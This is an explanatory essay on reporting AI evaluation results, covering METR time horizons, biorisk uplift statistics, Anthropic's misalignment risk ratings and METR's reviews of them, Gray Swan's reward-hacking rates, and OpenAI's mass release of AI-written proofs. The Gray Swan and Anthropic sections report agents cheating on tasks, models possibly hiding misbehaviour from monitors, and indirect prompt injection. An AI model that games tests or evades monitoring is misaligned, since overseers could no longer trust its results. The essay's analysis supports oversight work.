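The longer tasks made the human times less certain, and they are now mostly estimates. Faisal told readers this well below the headline. The headline includes one limit, that AI "Still Fails the Judgment Test", but omits the success rate and the kind of work.

METR had added work that needs judgement, asking models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models are improving at this work too. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas it had rated the models of a year earlier clearly below it.

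OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on METR's original set. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to measure this gap. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the internal figures at about 16 and 9 minutes.

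Naam's comparison shows how large the error can be when someone applies a METR horizon to ordinary office work, which METR had told people not to do. It does not show that METR measured its own tasks incorrectly, because the extrapolations convert scores from another index of AI capability into METR horizons, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar gap at Epoch AI. On real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, none of six models met the standard it expects of its employees, even though two of them led its capability index.

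### "At most a mild uplift"

An evaluator can also make a result sound more reassuring than it is. In January 2024 OpenAI published a study of whether GPT-4 helped people with tasks related to creating biological threats. It recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the answers on a ten-point scale.

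Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI summarized the results as "at most a mild uplift", and others repeated that phrase without the statistics.

"At most" implies an upper limit, which a non-significant difference does not establish. A trial with about 25 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, and a lower chance if the researchers correct for multiple comparisons. It would usually miss a smaller effect.

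The top of the confidence interval is the limit that matters. If scores had a standard deviation of 2 points (an invented figure), the interval around the experts' 0.88 would run from about −0.3 to 2.0. "We found no clear effect, but cannot rule out an improvement of 2 points" would then describe the result better than "at most a mild uplift". Whether 2 points is mild depends on what someone with the higher score could do.

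GPT-4 is long out of date, so the study is not a sound basis for judging current models, but other fields still use its design. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make an AI training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

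METR gave the 1.8 and its 95% interval in the same sentence. The comparison is between two AI models, so it does not show how much faster people work with AI than without it. Each METR research note also carries a label describing it as unpolished and less thoroughly reviewed than METR's full research posts.

### When the answer key is wrong

An evaluation can also fail because the grader marks correct answers wrong. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. Several answers they first marked wrong were correct, and the model had found errors in the human solutions. The model's final score was 49 out of 50.

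Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. If 4% of the key's answers are wrong and a model never makes the same mistakes as the key, the model can score at most 96%.

| Model's true accuracy | Measured accuracy | Share of "failures" caused by the key |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 67% | 9% |
| 90% | 86% | 26% |
| 98% | 94% | 66% |

Errors in the answer key matter little for the weakest model, but they cause about two-thirds of the strongest model's apparent failures. The test therefore couldn't distinguish a 98% model from a perfect one. METR gives the same reason for not publishing a 99% time horizon. If 2% of tasks were broken, every model would score at most 98%, and the estimated horizon would be zero.

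Rechecking only the answers marked wrong biases the score upward, because it misses answers wrongly marked right. A model may get such a mark by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program or by matching an incorrect answer key. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for such exploits in its runs, and several people then review the suspicious ones. An evaluator who rechecks failures should also recheck a random sample of passes and report how many grades changed in each direction.

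### A procedure for reporting an early result

1. **Check the grading before computing the score.** At minimum, have an expert who does not know which model gave an answer look at every failure of the best model and a sample of its passes. If the expert cannot settle a question, leave it out for all models and say how many were dropped.

2. **Put the interval in the headline figure.** "4 hours 49 minutes" sounds accurate to the minute. METR could have announced that Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of "roughly 2 to 20 hours on our software tasks, with a best estimate of 5". A journalist who wanted a single number would at least have had to choose it. For a result that shows no clear effect, give the largest effect that the data do not rule out.

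3. **List the inferences that the result does not support.** The list should name conclusions that readers are likely to draw, as METR's does, and give a reason for each. An evaluator can find them by showing a draft to a few outsiders and asking what they would do differently because of it. The list belongs next to the result, since by the time METR wrote its January note the graph had been in circulation for nine months.

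4. **Show how much the result depends on the analysis.** Rerun it with other defensible choices, such as a different curve, without the public tasks, or with different assumptions about the human times. Publish the results in one table, including those that make the work look fragile, and say whether they mostly point one way. METR did this a year after the graph first appeared. Publishing the data as well lets others try choices that the evaluator has not considered, as the Berkeley statisticians did.

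5. **State when the tests took place and who could change the text.** For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, METR (2026) gave September 23 as the date of its observations and pointed readers to a later report that drew on much more internal information. It also disclosed that Anthropic had been able to review and edit the summary, and that METR had signed off on the final wording.

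6. **Put the caveat inside the chart.** People copy images without the page around them. When METR published a chart of another trend in November 2026, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, complained that it was "clickbaity" and that many people would not read further. A time-horizon chart could show each model as a vertical bar covering its interval instead of a dot, and shade the region where the tasks run out. The vertical axis could read "Length of software task completed half the time, in hours a skilled person would need". Anyone who cropped that out would be left with a chart that has no units.

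## Publishing risk scores and ratings

Unlike a time horizon, which can be measured in hours, a risk rating such as "low" has no units. Most people who see the rating never see the judgements behind it, so they can't tell whether it was based on strong evidence or a guess.

People can also sort scores into a ranking, which seems to show who is better even when the gaps between neighbours are smaller than the errors in the scores. Anyone who has to act on the ranking needs a cut-off, and different users may choose different ones, as hospitals did with Epic's Deterioration Index.

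### Job-exposure scores

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much American work language models could speed up. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The study used 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, a US database covering 1,016 occupations. Human raters and GPT-4 each judged whether tasks were "exposed", meaning that a language model, or software built on one, would let a person do them in half the time or less at the same quality.

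"GPTs are GPTs" concluded that about 80% of American workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected, and about 19% at least half. The second figure depends heavily on the definition of exposure. By the human ratings, 3% of workers have more than half their tasks exposed to a language model on its own. Counting other generative models and the tools that companies might build around them raises this to as much as 49%.

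GPT-4 was rating work that models like itself might speed up, so it was important to compare its ratings with people's. The researchers had tuned its prompt to make its ratings agree with a sample of their own. They report that GPT-4 agreed with people about as much as its own responses agreed with each other. This suggests that GPT-4 could apply the rubric much as people did. It doesn't show that either was right about the time saved, because the raters judged written descriptions of tasks without timing anyone at work.

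Chance can also inflate agreement rates. About 15% of tasks were exposed to a language model alone. Two raters who each picked 15% of the tasks at random would agree on about 75% of them (0.85² + 0.15²), mostly tasks that neither picked. A publisher who reports agreement should therefore also report how much would be expected by chance.

Using these scores to forecast job losses would be a mistake, because Eloundou and colleagues did not predict how quickly employers would adopt the technology, and their measure does not distinguish between helping workers and replacing them. Employment could fall or rise at the same exposure score, depending on demand. Suppose workers in an occupation spend half their time on exposed tasks, and a model halves the time those tasks take. Each unit of output then needs 25% less labour. If customers buy the same amount, a quarter of the jobs disappear. If lower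 prices raise demand by a third, employment stays the same, and if demand rises by half, employment grows by 12.5%.

Employment figures alone therefore can't show whether an exposure score was right. Researchers can use them to test a forecast of job losses made in advance, by comparing high-scoring occupations with low-scoring ones in similar economic conditions.

*Working with AI* (2025), a Microsoft study of actual use of the company's Bing Copilot chatbot, measured how often Copilot completed a work activity, what users thought of the result, and how much of the activity it could handle ("scope"). Copilot did best at communicating, explaining and writing. The study also gave each occupation an "AI applicability score" based on these measures, and one chart lists the ten highest in descending order.

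"Applicability" is a better name than "exposure", which sounds like something to fear, but a list of ten occupations is still easy to copy under a headline about jobs at risk. The score also combines completion and scope, which had a correlation of only 0.45 for the goals users brought to Copilot and 0.22 for the actions Copilot performed. Another chart ranks activities by completion rate multiplied by the share of conversations in which Copilot showed at least moderate scope. An activity with 90% completion and 40% scope would tie with one at 60% for both, since both products are 0.36, although an employer who needs reliability would prefer the first. Publishing the components next to the total would let the employer see the difference.

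### Anthropic's rating of its own risk

AI laboratories also rate the danger of their own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., October 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. The new rating applied to the models Anthropic had on July 15.

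A reader can't tell from the new rating whether the models had become more dangerous or the evidence of their safety had weakened. Anthropic thought the evidence might still support "very low".

The rating is based on narrower verbal ratings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low", that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, and that if it has, Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to limit the catastrophic harm. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that Anthropic's risk model combines these ratings by multiplying separate factors for each kind of misalignment, including how likely the misalignment is and how likely safeguards are to fail. For misalignment already observed, the factors are high, low and low.

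Multiplying verbal ratings gives a very imprecise result. If "low" could mean anything from 1% to 10%, the product of two "low" ratings could be anything from 0.01% to 1%, a hundredfold range.

The factors are also not independent. Many of them depend on the assumption that the models are unlikely to be able to hide misbehaviour from Anthropic's monitoring. Suppose, with invented figures, that two factors are each 5% if this assumption holds and 50% if it fails, and that it has a 10% chance of failing. Each factor averages 9.5%, and multiplying the averages gives 0.9%. But both factors are higher when the assumption fails, so the correct answer is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.5², or 2.7%, three times as much. A laboratory that publishes such a rating should show how it changes if the most important shared assumption fails.

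METR reviewed the misalignment rating in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. However, they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

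These judgements are compatible. Someone can think a bridge is probably safe because little traffic crosses it, but that the inspection was too poor to prove it. A one-word rating can convey only the first judgement. METR made a similar pair of judgements about Anthropic's rating for the risks of automated AI research.

| Risk | Anthropic's rating | Does METR agree? | METR's reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
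| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low | Yes, as a best guess | The evidence could not confidently rule out misalignment |
| Automated AI research | Low | Yes | The models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold already |

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the source of the second row, puts its agreement and its reservation in the same bold sentence at the top, which makes it harder to quote one without the other. A heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) also includes both halves of the October review, that METR questions the report's methodology but affirms that risk is low. A laboratory could do the same in its own rating, for example "low, on weak evidence".

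METR's agreement depended on the models' limited capabilities, so it also becomes less relevant as models improve. The rating mainly covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that was slightly more capable overall, and its coverage date was before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. Quoting the rating for a later model takes it outside its tested range, so the rating itself should include the models and date it covers.

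Outside review gives less assurance when the laboratory controls what is published. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it made no redactions. METR saw much more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR disclosed this, so readers know they are partly relying on its judgement. If a laboratory ever secretly vetoed a critical review, the published reviews would be more favourable than the full set.

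A "low" risk rating from one company also can't be compared with a "low" from another. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make standardized claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Ranking companies by their own ratings would therefore mostly reward those that rate themselves generously.

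### Gray Swan's cheating rates

An outside tester can at least give every model the same test. In December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from its safety tests. One of these tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on its task to get a good score. The tracker gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%.

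*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. If each scenario had only one variant, each model would have 125 runs and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 4.1%, which is not a multiple of 0.8%, so at least some scenarios must have more than one variant. The calculations here assume ten runs per scenario, or 250 per model.

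The usual formula for a 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n the number of runs. For Astra it gives −0.3% to 1.9%, and a negative cheating rate is impossible. The Wilson interval works better near zero:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

This still assumes that the runs are independent, but runs of the same scenario tend to come out alike, just as a detector may misjudge everything one author writes. If all runs of each scenario came out the same, the 250 runs would contain only 25 independent results. The table gives the Wilson interval for 250 independent results and for 25.

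| Model | Cheating rate | Interval if all 250 runs are independent | Interval if only the 25 scenarios are |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.2% to 2.9% | 0% to 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 2.3% to 7.3% | 0.7% to 20% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.2% to 12% | 2.2% to 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 10% to 19% | 5.3% to 32% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 45% to 57% | 33% to 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 57% to 69% | 43% to 79% |

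The true figure is somewhere between those in the two columns. The effective number of independent runs is 25m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With ρ = 0.3, ten runs per scenario are equivalent to about 68 independent runs, and a hundred per scenario to only about 81. Gray Swan would gain much more by writing new scenarios than by repeating the old ones.

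Faisal gives one published interval, 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%. About 140 independent runs would produce an interval that wide. The next table uses 140 runs for every model and 25 as the worst case, though the right number may differ between models. A gap larger than the margin of error is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Comparison | Gap, in percentage points | Margin with 140 independent runs | Margin with 25 |
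|---|---|---|---|
| Astra and Fable 5.2 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon | 3.9 | 5.6 | 13.2 |
| Astra and Gemini 4 Neon | 7.2 | 4.7 | 11.2 |
| Fable 5.2 and Opus 5 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Grok 4.7 | 42.9 | 9.4 | 22.3 |
| Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.9 | 11.5 | 27.3 |

Only the gap between Neon and Grok exceeds the margin of error in both columns. Fable 5.2 tied for fifth place, but its true rank could be anywhere from first to at least eighth. Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly cheat more on this test than any of the Gemini 4 models, which scored 8.0% to 19.5%. Flash probably cheats more than Grok, but the gap only just exceeds the margin with 140 independent runs and is well within it with 25. Twenty models also make 190 pairs, so even if all the models were equally honest, about nine or ten pairs would appear to differ at the 95% level.

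Using the same scenarios for every model also has an advantage. Someone with the results for each scenario can subtract one model's rate from another's in each one and calculate the margin of error from those differences. Scenarios that produce high rates in every model then largely cancel out, so this comparison may settle rankings that can't be settled from the table. Gray Swan publishes its data for free, broken down by model and environment, so outsiders can attempt a version of this.

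None of these intervals accounts for mistakes in deciding what counts as cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in its own tests and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases. False alarms matter most when scores are low. If a scoring method wrongly flagged 1% of honest runs, a model that never cheated would score about 1%, which is higher than Astra's 0.8%. Astra's score could therefore reflect mostly cheating or mostly scoring errors. In 250 runs, 0.8% would be only two flagged runs, so a person could settle the question by reading them.

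Writers have already described the test's results loosely. Faisal wrote that Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios, which is impossible with 25 scenarios, since one scenario is 4%. He also gave readers an interval and told them that a low cheating score was "no safety certificate". Cawley's (2026) headline for *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* opened with a quotation applying the results to higher-stakes settings. That idea has some support in Anthropic research cited by Faisal, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But this research doesn't show that a model scoring 8% is more dangerous in a power station than one scoring 4%.

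Models also rank differently depending on the hazard. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant on Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. A buyer whose agent reads emails from strangers might reasonably prefer a model that resists these attacks, even if it ranks worse on cheating.

### Choosing a number, a band or a rank

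A number is more useful than a band when readers know their own costs and the publisher doesn't. Suppose a company can have a person review each run of an agent for $2, and a cheat that nobody notices costs $50. If the reviewer catches every cheat, reviewing is worthwhile when the cheating rate is above 2/50, or 4%. For a company that would lose $1,000, the threshold is 0.2%. Gray Swan can't know these costs, so a band labelled "safe" would be wrong for some of its readers. A number with an interval lets each company apply its own threshold.

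| Interval compared with a 4% threshold | Example | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely below | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.2% to 2.9% | Review a sample of runs |
| On both sides | Claude Opus 5.5, 1.2% to 7.8% | Review every run until the company's own tests settle the rate |
| Entirely above | Grok 4.7, 45% to 57% | Review every run or use another model |

The Astra and Grok intervals are the optimistic ones from the earlier table. The decisions also depend on the company's tasks resembling Gray Swan's scenarios, so a cautious company would test the agent on its own tasks first.

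A band suits a judgement such as Anthropic's better than a figure like 0.7%, which would suggest a precision that nobody has. But the company has to say what it may do in each band. "Low" might mean that it can use the model internally under existing monitoring, and the next band up might mean that it must add specific checks first. If the bands aren't defined this way, the move from "very low" to "low" could alarm readers without requiring the company to do anything.

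Bands also need a rule for borderline cases. If a tracker set a boundary between bands at 5%, a model whose true rate was 4.1% would score above 5% in about 30% of repeat tests, given an interval as wide as the one for Opus 5.5. The publisher could assign a band only when the whole interval falls within that band, and mark the rest "borderline".

Ranks based on provisional scores are rarely worth publishing. Most readers want to know whether a model is good enough for their purpose, and a rank doesn't show that, since the best of 20 bad models still ranks first. If a publisher wants to show an order, it can group models whose scores are too close to distinguish and list them alphabetically within each group. For job-exposure scores, an alphabetical list of occupations would let workers look up their own without highlighting a top ten.

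The publisher has little control over who quotes a public score. Gray Swan releases its charts and data under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit, including a developer advertising its own model. The tracker's suggested citation contains the firm's name, the tracker's name and its web address, but no test date or interval. A complete sentence to quote would be more useful: "In Gray Swan's test of 25 scenarios in November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs (95% interval 1.2% to 7.8%)." Reviewers have more control over how they are quoted, because they can negotiate before they start. METR could agree to review a rating only if the laboratory promised to quote METR's reservations whenever it quoted METR's agreement.

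## Publishing large batches of AI-generated results

One person can read two flagged transcripts in an afternoon, but a laboratory that publishes hundreds of AI-written proofs at once releases far more than its staff can check. Outsiders who didn't ask for the work therefore end up doing much of the checking. OpenAI's mathematics releases in 2026 grew from ten attempted proofs in February to 722 manuscripts in October.

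### February: ten attempts

First Proof is a set of ten research problems whose authors already had solutions. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and posted every attempt on February 14. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), posted on February 20, at least five of the attempts had a high chance of being correct and several others were still under review. OpenAI at first thought its attempt at problem 2 was also likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis.

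"Likely correct" was OpenAI's opinion, which is weaker than a status label that records an actual check. The error came to light within a week, partly because somebody already knew how to solve the problem. With an open problem, checkers have no solution to compare a proof with.

The success rate of five out of ten also reflected human help. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested strategies to retry, asked the model to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented, and for some problems picked the best of a few attempts. The company admitted that this was less clean than a proper evaluation. But it had published an attempt at each of the ten problems, so outsiders could see the failures too.

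### August: ten formalized proofs

OpenAI released its ten August results with formalized proofs. It said its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and that it took responsibility for their correctness.

This time OpenAI reported the cost of the solutions but not how many problems it had spent money on without solving, as Willison (2026) pointed out. Without that number, nobody could work out how often the model succeeds, though the formalized proofs are no less true.

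### October: 722 manuscripts

On September 21, OpenAI announced that a newer internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems (OpenAI, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*). OpenAI gave no details of most of them, so mathematicians working on an open problem couldn't tell whether theirs was among them.

The manuscripts followed on October 6. OpenAI sorted them into 372 groups, one for each problem, and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and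 solutions to special cases of another 27%.

The figure of 4,000 helps readers judge the results as well as the model. Suppose OpenAI's internal checks wrongly passed 1% of the failed attempts (an invented rate). With more than 3,600 failures, about 37 of the 372 published results would be wrong, or 10%. If the model had tried only 400 problems and solved nearly all of them, the same checks would have let through almost no errors. The base-rate problem described earlier for honest students also applies to failed proofs.

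OpenAI put a notice in the repository that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". This is better than a warning about the whole batch because readers know which results to doubt. But "could have issues" doesn't indicate how many of those results are wrong, which could be one in a hundred or one in five.

### What a formalized proof settles

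If a formalized proof passes the computer's check, its formal statement of the theorem is true, and nobody needs to trust the model that wrote it. Somebody still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. It can be written as "for every number n there is a prime p larger than n such that p + 2 is also prime". If the writer forgets "larger than n", the statement becomes trivial, because p = 3 works for every n. Lean would accept a short proof of this version, but that proof would not settle the conjecture.

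Comparing two statements usually takes much less work than checking a proof. One of the October manuscripts is a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region that nobody had been able to rule out before. Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, the mathematical library that Lean users share, so there is little room for a mistake. If Mathlib has no suitable definition, the laboratory has to write one, and whoever compares the statements has to read that too.

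Leech and colleagues counted complete formalized proofs for 42% of the 372 problems, or about 156. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* put the share of results at about a third, perhaps because of a different way of counting. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed as of October 10 that the formal statements matched the original problems. The other 216 or so problems had no complete formal proof. If all 37 wrong results in the invented example were in this group, the group's error rate would be 17%.

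### Status labels in practice

*OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) gives a reading list of 188 of the papers, mainly in theoretical computer science and combinatorics. The list quotes OpenAI's notice at the top and puts a "Lean" badge next to each problem with a formalization in the company's repository. It kept the caveat, which journalists often left out when they wrote about preprints, and a badge attached to each entry is easy to carry over.

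The badge is still rather coarse because it applies to a family of papers on one problem. The 40 families in theoretical computer science contain 73 papers, so a reader can't tell from the badge alone which papers in a family have a formal proof, or whether anyone has compared the statements. If an entry has no badge, its proof might have been read by three experts or by nobody.

A laboratory could use a slightly longer list of labels:

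| Label | What a reader can rely on | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written, no person has read it | The model produced a complete argument | Whether the argument is right |
| Read by a named expert | A competent person found no error | Errors the expert missed |
| Formalized, statement not compared | The formal statement is true | Whether it matches the problem |
| Formalized, statement confirmed by a named expert | The problem has a correct solution | Whether the work is new and properly credited |
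| Formalized, assuming a named result | The argument is right if that result is | Whether the assumed result is right |

Each label should come with a list of any unchecked results the proof depends on, since one of them could be false even if the proof's own reasoning is sound.

### One sign error and three withdrawals

On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch reported that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and, with it, a construction used in the other two. OpenAI attached an explanation of the gap to each manuscript.

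In addition to withdrawing three mathematics papers, OpenAI revised 14 others. According to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, the changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and one outdated citation. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company tries to fix errors promptly and withdraws a paper if it can't fix them, and compared this iterative process to that of any research manuscript.

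Leech and colleagues also think repairs on this scale are normal for frontier research. But a human author with one new theorem usually builds on results that others have had time to check, while a model producing a batch can build on its own results from the same week.

One such proof concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm could decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. OpenAI's 62-page manuscript depends on two other new results in the release, and nobody had confirmed either one by October 10. The proof is therefore secure only if all three pieces of work are correct. If each is 95% likely to be correct and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are correct is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%.

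The table gives the chance that all three are right, depending on how many of them somebody has checked conclusively.

| Pieces checked | Each unchecked piece 90% likely to be right | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 86% | 97% |
| One | 81% | 90% | 98% |
| Two | 90% | 95% | 99% |

The same model wrote all three pieces, so their errors may not be independent, but this has a limited effect. If each piece has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are right is between 85% and 95%, however their errors are related. If one piece is wrong, the final theorem may still be true, but it no longer has a proof.

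Dependence between results also affects which to check first. Suppose one result supports four others, and each of the five arguments is 95% likely to be right. The supporting result then has a 95% chance of holding up, and each of the others about 90%, so on average 4.56 of the five will hold up. If the laboratory formalizes the supporting result, the average rises to 4.80. If it formalizes the argument for one of the other four, the average rises only to 4.61, about a fifth of the gain.

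Four other papers in the October release cite the zeta function result. OpenAI had formalized it, so it is much safer to build on than the results behind the Hilbert manuscript. A laboratory could publish a map of these dependencies with the batch so that readers would know at once which papers an error affects.

### The Advisory Group's recommendations

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine members, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, and they decided to form an independent group instead. AGMAI takes no payment and has no power over any company's decisions.

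AGMAI asked mathematicians how laboratories should release AI-generated results and received more than 600 replies. It published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on September 29, a week before OpenAI's release, and said that a clear plurality of respondents supported its recommendations. People chose whether to reply, so the survey may not represent mathematicians in general.

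The recommendations distinguish papers that a responsible mathematician fully understands from papers that nobody yet understands. The first kind should go through the usual channels of preprint, peer review and talks. Most of the document is about the second kind. The table compares the group's requests with what OpenAI had done in its October release, mainly as described in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and by Leech and colleagues.

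| Recommendation | What OpenAI did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use | Continued, and defended the practice | No |
| Release significant results as soon as possible | Published 15 days after announcing that it had more than 100 | Yes |
| Search the literature and cite related ideas, even if the model found them independently | Promised better citations in future releases | In doubt |
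| Write each proof as a readable, conventional paper | Published manuscripts, and promised better exposition in future | Partly |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI laboratory controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes | Used its own GitHub repository, with rules for revisions and citations, while looking for a community host | Partly |
| Avoid using the release as marketing | Presented it as a contribution to science | Disputed |
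| For each result, publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time and the cost | Gave prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten results, and an average figure for computing | Partly |
| Formalize as far as possible, to community standards, and state the status of the rest | Formalized about 42% and warned about the others | Partly |
| Explain how the problems were chosen and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Published statistics on the problems attempted | Partly |
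| Pay for work that helps people understand the results, with independent institutions choosing what to fund | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes | Promised |

The community standards for formalization include a "challenge file" that contains only the statement to be proved. A program can confirm that the proof establishes exactly that statement, and a mathematician can read the file to compare the statement with the problem.

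Some of these requests, such as finding an independent repository, were hard to meet in a week. Providing the prompts should have been easy, since most results came from a single prompt and OpenAI presumably still had them. The prompts would help outsiders judge how much guidance the model had received.

OpenAI said it had "drawn on" the group's advice. That is accurate, but a reader could think the group had approved the release. A laboratory that cites outside advisers would do better to publish a table like this one itself, with a reason for each recommendation it did not follow.

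### Objections to the release

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) is a voluntary group of professional mathematicians that aims to protect mathematics from the threat it sees in AI. In a statement on October 7, AHM (2026) wrote that mathematicians had not asked for this work and that publishing more than 700 files at once was "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power". It urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, published the statement as a guest post on his blog.

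The association accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from the Advisory Group while ignoring the group's central premise, that companies should not test advanced problems on internal models. OpenAI did decline that request. But the group also wrote its recommendations for the case where laboratories test anyway, and it wanted significant results published as soon as possible. Once the results existed, withholding them would also have gone against the group's advice.

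The objection to the size of the batch is stronger. When a mathematician sends a journal one flawed paper, it mostly takes up the time of the mathematician and a couple of referees. The people best placed to check OpenAI's 216 or so unformalized solutions are specialists with their own work to do, and they can't easily ignore a claimed solution to a problem they have spent years on.

People were already complaining about credit in August. Howlett's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported the charge, which a formal proof does not answer. The Advisory Group's request for a literature search addresses it directly. It would take less work for a laboratory to run that search before release than for hundreds of mathematicians to look for their own ideas in the manuscripts.

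Authorship is also disputed. OpenAI listed itself as the author of the October papers. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician in Montreal, objected to this in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He also objected to the idea that a problem is "solved" on the day a company releases a proof. He believes results that Lean has verified, but considers that belief an appeal to authority until he has studied the proof and convinced himself.

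Friedman asks for more than is necessary to establish that a theorem is true. A formal proof whose statement somebody has confirmed is better evidence than most referees' reports. Friedman's argument is stronger when it concerns understanding, since a mathematician who has only the formal proof knows that the theorem is true but not why, and will find it hard to use the idea elsewhere.

### OpenAI's reasons

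OpenAI gave several reasons for publishing in this way. It said that it wanted the results to enable further work in mathematics, that it has to keep testing internal models on hard problems to develop tools for scientists, and that it was working towards releasing the model that produced the results. It had also argued in August that naming a person as the author of a proof generated entirely by an AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and human intellectual work.

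The argument about authorship is good, but it leaves readers with nobody to question. In August, OpenAI's staff had prepared the manuscripts, and the company accepted responsibility for their correctness. In October, it warned that some results might be wrong, which moved part of that responsibility to the reader.

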